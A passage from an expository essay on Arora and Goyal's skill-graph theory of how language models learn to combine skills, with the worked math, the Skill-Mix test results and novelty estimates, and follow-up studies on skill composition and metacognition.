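is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between coins with probabilities p and q of heads. The product αβ must be less than 1.

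The proof counts the ways the guarantee could fail. Suppose there are T texts and S skills, and we choose θT texts as the failures and αS skills as the affected skills. The failed texts have kθT lines to skills, and each line reaches an affected skill with probability α. The choice is bad if a share αβ or more of the lines reach affected skills. This is like getting a share αβ or more of heads in kθT tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α, which has a probability of about 2 to the power −kθT·KL(αβ‖α).

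There are about 2 to the power H(θ)T ways to pick the failed texts. There are at most 2 to the power S ways to pick the victims, which matters little because S is much smaller than T. The expected number of bad choices is therefore about 2 to the power

T × [H(θ) − kθ · KL(αβ‖α)]

Under the theorem's condition this exponent is a huge negative number, so there are almost certainly no bad choices. If more than a share α of the skills had failures on more than βθ of their texts, those skills and the failed texts would be a bad choice, so this almost certainly doesn't happen.

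For example, suppose each text needs eight skills, the model fails on 10% of texts, and α is 0.2. With base-2 logarithms, H(0.1) is 0.469 and kθ is 0.8, so the divergence must exceed 0.586. This requires αβ to exceed about 0.613, so β is about 3.07. For at least 80% of skills, the model therefore fails on at most about 31% of the texts that need them. If the model fails on only 5% of all texts, that limit drops to about 16.5%.

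The 31% is three times the average rate because the theorem allows for the worst case and its counting method is loose. Even if the model failed on exactly the tenth of texts that need the most skills from a chosen fifth of all skills, it would fail on an average of only about 23% of the texts that need each of those skills.

The guarantee is stronger when texts need more skills. If a model fails on 10% of texts, the bound on its failure rate for 80% of skills is about 40% with four skills per text and 24% with sixteen. With two skills per text, there is no bound. Arora and Goyal infer that complex text, such as college reading, should teach skills better than primary-school text if the loss falls equally fast on both. They knew of no scaling study that had separated texts by quality to test this.

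### Ten times the scale, twice the skills

Suppose developers now scale up both parameters and data tenfold. The excess loss roughly halves, and the share of failed texts drops from 10% to 5%. To study pairs of skills, one can join the texts two by two at random and count a double text as failed if either half failed. At most 10% of double texts fail. Each double text needs 16 random skills, which can be grouped into eight random pairs.

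The theorem holds whatever the points in the graph represent, so it also applies to pairs of skills. Since k is again 8 and θ is again 0.1, the larger model fails on at most 31% of the texts for at least 80% of pairs. It is therefore at least as good with pairs as the smaller model was with single skills.

Another tenfold scale-up gives the same guarantee for sets of four skills. Arora summarized the rule in his 2023 talk as "K doubles". It requires scaling both parameters and data, because scaling only one leaves the other term of the excess loss in place, although Quanta Magazine described it as scaling either one. The rule is a lower bound, so actual gains could be larger.

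Arora and Goyal call the effect "slingshot generalization" because the model seems to become competent faster than the usual theory of learning from examples would allow. In their example, there are 10,000 skills, and a model trained on 10^10 tokens, roughly the amount used for models like GPT-2, handles single skills well. Increasing the training data tenfold three times, to 10^13 tokens, and scaling the parameters to match should produce a model that handles most sets of 2³ = 8 skills as well as the smaller model handles single skills.

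There are (10^4)^8 = 10^32 such 8-tuples. Even if each of the 10^13 training tokens had introduced a new 8-tuple, training would have covered only one in 10^19 of them. If the order of the skills is ignored, there are still about 2.5 × 10^27 sets. The model must therefore be competent at combinations it never saw in training. This is Arora's theoretical case against the stochastic parrot view and the idea behind his Skill-Mix test. However, "equally well" can be a modest standard, as the 31% shows, and the argument requires that each text need at least eight skills.

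### How much the assumptions carry

The scaling law already implies much of the conclusion, because it describes loss on text the model has not trained on. If nearly every new text needs an unseen combination of skills, a model that failed on unseen combinations would fail on nearly every new text, and its loss would be high. Measured losses are low, so the model must be able to handle such combinations. The theorem quantifies this reasoning but, as Arora and Goyal accept, does not explain how a network generalizes. They regard the scaling law as a measure of a powerful "inductive bias", a built-in tendency to generalize in some ways rather than others. They also see the theory's simplicity as an advantage, because it shows which new abilities should not be surprising.

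In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that the law itself holds in models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only after they extensively tuned training settings such as the learning rate. They saw no law when they tried four combinations of settings per model size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

The link from loss to understanding is less certain. Lourie, Hu and Cho concluded in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) that pretraining loss predicts performance on other tasks surprisingly well, but the relationship is "far from absolute". *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) found that open models with the same loss could perform differently. It suggests that the average loss over all tokens hides the loss on the few tokens that matter for a given ability.

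Arora and Goyal note that two models with the same loss can differ somewhat. Such differences matter less to their theory if the models learned from different data, because the doubling rule compares larger and smaller models from one family. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if they learned from the same data, even when their sizes and designs differ. Still, some skills don't suit cloze questions. Arora and Goyal give the example of irony, where one of the answer choices would explain the joke.

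Random mixing is the assumption most open to doubt. In real text, certain skills tend to occur together, and a text that needs organic chemistry rarely needs contract law. If most texts draw on a limited number of these groupings, the 10^32 possible combinations are a poor measure of what the model must handle, because it may have seen most of the combinations that occur. Arora and Goyal respond by dividing text into clusters, such as news, science and code, and applying the theorem within each. This removes unlikely mixtures such as chemistry and law, but it still assumes random mixing within a cluster. They also concede that the theory cannot predict how fast loss falls in each cluster.

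*Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) showed that this gap matters. The researchers trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine computing budgets to find the best split between parameters and data. The best split used more parameters for factual questions and more data for code. This difference remained when both skills had the same share of relevant training text, although limited compute meant the researchers could test this only at the smallest budget. A single figure for excess loss therefore averages over skills that improve at different rates, and a tenfold scale-up need not double the combinations in every cluster.

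Rare skills are another weak spot in the theory, since they could make up much of the fifth for which the theorem guarantees nothing. Arora and Goyal expect combinations of frequent skills to emerge first. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) supply a mechanism for this, which the 2023 theory lacks. In their experiments, a small network briefly learned a rare task, then lost it as training on common tasks overwrote what it had learned. A larger network had spare capacity after learning the common tasks, so it retained the rare task until the next example. They then added invented tasks to the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the rare, complex ones.

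However, rarer skills do not always take proportionally longer to learn. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, because the network improved at it quickly once it had learned the common task, which then no longer dominated the updates.

Arora and Goyal acknowledge that their theory covers only texts like those in the training data, and that a model may never learn many skills and combinations and may misapply those it does learn. The theory deals with answering questions about a text, and they leave writing for future work. Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the theory's assumptions were "not crazy by any means". That seems fair for a first theory, though a reasonable assumption can still be wrong by enough to change how many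 combinations a model masters.

### Sudden jumps, plateaus and the order of learning

In Arora and Goyal's theory, competence rises gradually, which they say is how most abilities improve. But some abilities seem to appear suddenly, and Nayak and Varshney (2024) changed the graph to allow for this in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*. In their version, a model learns concepts from texts and builds skills out of concepts. It learns a concept when that is the only one in a text it doesn't yet know, much as a decoder fills in the missing symbols of a damaged message one at a time. They derive from this that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, a Chinchilla finding that earlier skill-graph theories had assumed.

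In a later theory, two skills are linked if they occur together often enough in training. The theory also assumes that a model that can combine skill A with B, and B with C, can combine A with C. Links multiply as training data grows, and once the average skill has more than one link, a large connected network suddenly forms. The model can then combine any skills within it. Harder skills connect later, so accuracy on a task that needs both easy and hard skills can jump, level off and jump again. The theory's weakness is that it assumes models can combine skills in ways they haven't seen, which Arora and Goyal had tried to derive.

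Some jumps in ability may be due to chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that the same task could show smooth or sudden improvement depending on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. When training tends to end in either clear success or clear failure, the probability of success can rise smoothly with scale while individual models appear to leap. Such leaps are compatible with a theory that predicts gradual improvement on average.

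These theories concern what a model learns in training, but a reasoning model also does better when it works longer on a problem. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, extend Nayak and Varshney's graph to this case by treating reasoning as a partly random search through the skills the model has learned. In their theory, longer reasoning can produce a sudden gain on a task where adding parameters has stopped helping.

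Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on whether combinations come after their parts, in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*. They tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters at intervals during training, using 53 simple tasks and 38 that chain simple ones together. One chained task turns "run" into "RUNNING". In 54 of 76 cases, the combination emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 it came before one of them, and in three before both. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last.

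Arora and Goyal's theory fits the usual lag between single skills and combinations, since pairs of skills reach a given guarantee only after a further scale-up. It explains less about the stable order, because it distinguishes skills only by their frequency. Some of the order may also come from how Liu and colleagues measured it. Models agreed on the order when "emerged" meant reaching a fixed accuracy, but agreed substantially less when it meant reaching a given fraction of each model's own best score. Liu and colleagues also tracked models through training instead of measuring how many skills models of different sizes could combine, so their results do not test the doubling rule.

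## Do models combine skills in ways absent from their training text?

Arora and Goyal's theory implies that a large enough model can combine skills that never appeared together in its training text. Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, tested this in *Skill-Mix* (2023) by asking chatbots to write short texts that each showed several randomly chosen skills. GPT-4 did well enough with five and six skills that the researchers concluded some of its combinations were new.

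### How Skill-Mix works

The researchers collected 101 language skills from textbooks and Wikipedia, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (the argument "if P then Q; P; therefore Q"). They also chose 100 topics, including sewing, beekeeping and the Ottoman Empire. Every skill has a Wikipedia entry or listing, so any model's training text probably included it, but the topics are rare, with names that make up about one word in a million. The researchers published only ten skills and ten topics so that developers could not train models for the test.

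In Skill-Mix(k), a program randomly picks k skills and one topic. The model gets a definition and an example of each skill, and must write a short text on the topic that shows all k skills. It can then improve its answer. The answer may have at most k − 1 sentences, so at least one sentence must show two or more skills.

For one prompt, GPT-4 had to write three sentences about duelling that show self-serving bias, metaphor, everyday physics and a statistical syllogism, which argues from what is usually true to a particular case. GPT-4 wrote as a boastful duellist who calls the fight a dance and says his victory is as certain as a dropped object falling. He reasons that he must be nimble because most famous duellists are, and that only uneven ground could make him lose. The answer had four sentences, but GPT-4 corrected the length when asked to check its work. The researchers tried some four-skill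 prompts themselves and needed more than seven minutes for each.

A second model grades the answers. It gives one point for each skill and one each for keeping to the topic, making sense and respecting the sentence limit. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-Chat as graders. Each tested model wrote three answers to every prompt, and only the best one counted, which raises the scores considerably. A model with a 14% chance of full marks on any one answer would have about a 36% chance of getting them on at least one of three.

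The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each of three models earned full marks from GPT-4. The strict version gives no credit for a skill that the answer names, and it leaves out 17 skills common in ordinary text.

| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, strict | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
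| GPT-3.5-turbo, strict | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, strict | 22 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

These results are from 2023 models, and there seem to be no published Skill-Mix scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. At the time, the test revealed differences that popular rankings did not show. Xwin-LM-70B, built on LLaMA-2, had just overtaken GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval ranking, yet it scored 8% at k = 5 against GPT-4's 36%. Within the LLaMA-2 family, scores at k = 2 rose with size, from 5% to 22% to 28%. This fits the prediction of Arora and Goyal's theory that larger models combine skills better, but it does not test the theory's doubling rule, which requires more data as well as more parameters.

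### Were the combinations new?

A model could in principle score well by copying passages that already show the right skills. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated how many passages in the training text show an average combination of k skills and a topic:

p_s^k · p_t · L

Here p_s is the average share of passages that show a given skill, p_t is the average share that concern a given topic, and L is the number of sentences in the text. OpenAI keeps GPT-4's training text secret, so the researchers used RedPajama, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens with fewer than 50 billion sentences. They had GPT-4 judge thousands of random passages and concluded, with 95% confidence for each figure, that p_s is at most 0.0144 and p_t at most 0.0022. This gives

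k = 4: 0.0144⁴ × 0.0022 × 5×10¹⁰ ≈ 4.7

k = 5: 0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 5×10¹⁰ ≈ 0.07

k = 6: 0.0144⁶ × 0.0022 × 5×10¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

At k = 4 the test can't demonstrate novelty, because an average combination would already occur nearly five times in the training text. At k = 5 the text could contain at most 7% of all combinations, even if every matching passage showed a different one. A model that succeeds on more than 7% must therefore succeed on some that are absent from the text.

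The researchers also applied a stricter test, which required more than a third of the successes to be new. If a model's score is α and the text contains at most a share x of the combinations, then the share that are new successes is at least α − x. This exceeds α/3 when α is greater than 3x/2, which gives a threshold of about 0.10 at k = 5 and 0.0015 at k = 6. GPT-4's strict scores were 0.12 and 0.08. On these figures, the evidence for novelty is strong at k = 6 but only narrowly passes the test at k = 5.

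The scores are uncertain. The researchers appear to have computed the strict scores from their original 100 prompts by dropping every prompt that included a common skill. With 17 of 101 skills excluded, about 39 prompts should remain at k = 5 and 32 at k = 6, so GPT-4's scores represent about five successes at k = 5 and two or three at k = 6. Five successes in 39 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 27%, which includes the bar of 10%. At k = 6, the bar is so low that a model below it would be very unlikely to succeed even twice.

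GPT-4 probably also learned from more text than RedPajama contains. With 10 trillion words, the size Arora assumed in his 2023 talk, the expected number of passages would exceed 0.5 at k = 5 but would still be only about 0.01 at k = 6. The estimates of p_s and p_t also come from three-sentence passages, while an answer may have four sentences at k = 5 and five at k = 6. If the frequencies grow in proportion to length, this correction alone raises the expected number to about 0.4 at k = 5 and 0.035 at k = 6. Either correction alone leaves the k = 6 figure below GPT-4's score, but the two together would raise it to about 0.3, well above that score. The true number could be lower, since the calculation uses the upper ends of the frequency estimates.

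The formula also assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. Some skills probably cluster. For example, a newspaper column that contains one fallacy may well contain several. Clustering would make passages with five or six skills more common than the formula predicts, but those passages would tend to repeat the same few combinations, so the text would not necessarily contain a larger share of the possible combinations.

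GPT-4 graded its own answers, which is a concern because models can favor their own work. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat gave itself full marks on 90% of prompts at k = 2 and 47% at k = 3, where GPT-4 had given it 28% and 2%. Yu and colleagues noticed a smaller bias of this kind in the GPT family. However, LLaMA-2 also gave GPT-4 full marks on 63% of prompts at k = 5 and 27% at k = 6, so GPT-4's lead does not depend on grading itself. In a small trial, five human researchers disagreed with one another about as much as their average differed from GPT-4's marks. The researchers were stricter about whether a text made sense; the model graders awarded the point for this more than 90% of the time.

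Even a perfect estimate would show only that GPT-4 combined familiar skills and topics in new ways, which Bender's description of a parrot allows. The prompt also defines the skills, and the sentence limit forces only one overlap between them, so a model can show most of them separately. Success shows that a model can write to a specification that was probably absent from its training text, but not that it understands a topic such as duelling.

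### Can small models learn to combine skills?

Skill-Mix seemed to show that only very large models could combine more than two or three skills. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, again including Arora, found in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) that small models improve a lot after training on about 14,000 good examples.

They divided the 101 skills by type, using the 53 literary and rhetorical skills for training and holding out the other 48, such as logic, common sense and reasoning about other minds, for testing. GPT-4 wrote texts that showed one, two or three skills, and they kept the 13,957 that earned full marks. The held-out skills appeared only in the single-skill texts. The researchers then trained two open models, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, on these 13,957 texts.

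With three held-out skills, LLaMA's score rose from 4% to 37% and Mistral's from 8% to 49%. The models also improved at combining more skills than any training example had shown: with four held-out skills, LLaMA rose from 1% to 9% and Mistral from 1% to 26%. With five, Mistral reached 13%, but LLaMA reached only 2%. The researchers say this goes beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, which covers only skills in the training texts and combinations of no more skills than those texts contain. They suggest the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining skills.

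A control experiment supports this reading, because getting better at individual skills did not make LLaMA better at combining them. Training only on single-skill texts raised its score on individual training skills from 52% to 87%, but its score on pairs of them stayed about the same (17% before, 15% after). Training also worked better on 8,000 texts that included some with three skills than on about 10,000 texts with only one or two.

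To check that GPT-4 was not favouring models trained on its own writing, the researchers also had Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus grade the answers. Claude's grades were higher but showed the same improvement. The study is also limited because the researchers could not afford to repeat the training with different random seeds, and because the skills are, in their words, "near relatives". Part of what the models learned may have been how to fit several skills into a few sentences, which single-skill examples do not teach.

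The small models passed the novelty test on training skills but not on held-out skills. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues assumed a training text of 2 trillion tokens, which could contain 11% of five-skill combinations. After further training that included about 1,000 four-skill texts, LLaMA and Mistral scored 16% and 23% when combining five uncommon training skills. On held-out skills they scored 5% and 2%.

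Researchers have since used Skill-Mix to study whether a small model can combine skills it learned separately. In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025), models based on Qwen 2.5-7B learned three skills one at a time and then had to combine two of them. Models trained to write out their reasoning in a format designed for combination scored 8.8% higher on average than models trained with the standard format, across tasks that included some from Skill-Mix. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) describes a method of adding a new, learned token to the model's vocabulary for each skill. Llama 3.2-3B was weak at modus ponens and statistical syllogism. With the tokens for both skills in the prompt, it could show the two skills together, although it had never trained on the pair.

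Models can also fail to combine skills. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports experiments with the same kind of learned token on 27 ordered pairs of simple operations. Models that failed to apply two operations in a single call succeeded when the second operation was moved to a second call. They had learned both skills but had difficulty using them together, much as in the control experiment with LLaMA.

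### Can a model name the skills it uses?

People chose the skills in Skill-Mix. *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs* (Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues, including Arora, 2024) tested whether a model could draw up such a list itself. The team had GPT-4 name the skill needed for each of 7,500 training problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. It produced about 5,000 names, many so specific that they would probably never apply to another problem. GPT-4 then merged them into 117 broader skills, such as understanding triangles.

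To solve a new problem, GPT-4 first picked the relevant skill from the list and then received worked examples of that skill. It solved 53.9% of the test problems this way, compared with 42.2% when it saw the same standard examples every time. When the examples were matched only by broad topic, such as algebra or geometry, it solved 50.3%, so the skill labels account for less than four of the nearly twelve percentage points gained.

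Didolkar and colleagues take the fact that GPT-4's labels were useful as evidence of metacognition, a model's knowledge of its own thinking. But the labels also helped Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker model from another company, so they probably describe the problems rather than GPT-4's own thinking. GPT-4 could have learned to describe problems this way from textbooks and teaching materials.

The same idea led to a method for making training data. *Instruct-SkillMix* (Kaur, Park and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to list the skills a helpful assistant needs, then to write requests that called for random pairs of these skills, along with good answers. About 4,000 examples cost less than $600. After training on them, the base version of Meta's LLaMA-3-8B scored 42.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a grader model compares each answer with one from a strong reference model. Meta's chat version of the same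 model scored 22.9%, Claude 3 Opus 40.5% and GPT-4o 57.5%.

The comparison with Claude holds only on that test. On WildBench, which has more varied requests and penalizes bad answers more heavily, the small model scored −36.9 and Claude 3 Opus scored −21.2. Kaur and colleagues write that their results "look stronger on paper than they actually are".

Combining skills also contributed little. Mistral-7B scored 38.3% on AlpacaEval after training on 1,000 examples, whether each example used one skill or two. Most of the benefit came from having the teacher model list skills, though the teacher's strength also matters. In one comparison, training on Alpaca, an older dataset, gave a score of 10.1%, which rose to 19.6% when GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the dataset's answers. Skill-based examples from the same teacher gave 27.5%. Instruct-SkillMix is therefore good evidence that a strong model can list useful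 skills, but weak evidence that training on combinations of them makes a better assistant.

Psychologists usually use "metacognition" to mean something more demanding, the ability to monitor and adjust one's own thinking. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research and finds that models' ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones is generally "weak to moderate". In the studies it reviews, models predicted their own success somewhat better than chance, but did not improve at this as they became familiar with a task. They were often overconfident and, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how they had done.

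Some findings are more favourable. Ackerman found that models can sometimes anticipate their own answers and use that knowledge. Another study found that GPT-5, unlike GPT-4o, was about as good as people at describing how it weighed the factors in a decision. But the survey also reports that reasoning models were no better than other models at predicting their own success. This counts against Arora's 2025 suggestion that metacognition explains much of what reasoning models can do, unless by metacognition he means only the ability to name and choose skills.

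### A counterexample that nobody knew

In July 2026 a language model helped settle a famous problem in algebra, the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn n numbers into n new ones. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that one can undo the map near a point exactly when the determinant there is not zero. The conjecture stated that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the whole map.

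On 20 July Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a three-dimensional map that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

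The model cannot have copied a known counterexample from its training text, because nobody knew of one. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the discovery, what mathematicians had believed before it. Claude replied that no counterexample existed in the literature and that the problem was still open.

Skill-Mix estimated that some of GPT-4's successful texts were new but could not identify which ones, and the estimate relied on scores GPT-4 itself had assigned. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a single result that was certainly new to mathematics, and anyone can check it by calculation. It does not show which skills the model combined or how often such attempts fail. Skill-Mix gives a success rate because it draws its prompts at random, whereas the counterexample became famous as an AI result because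 the attempt succeeded.
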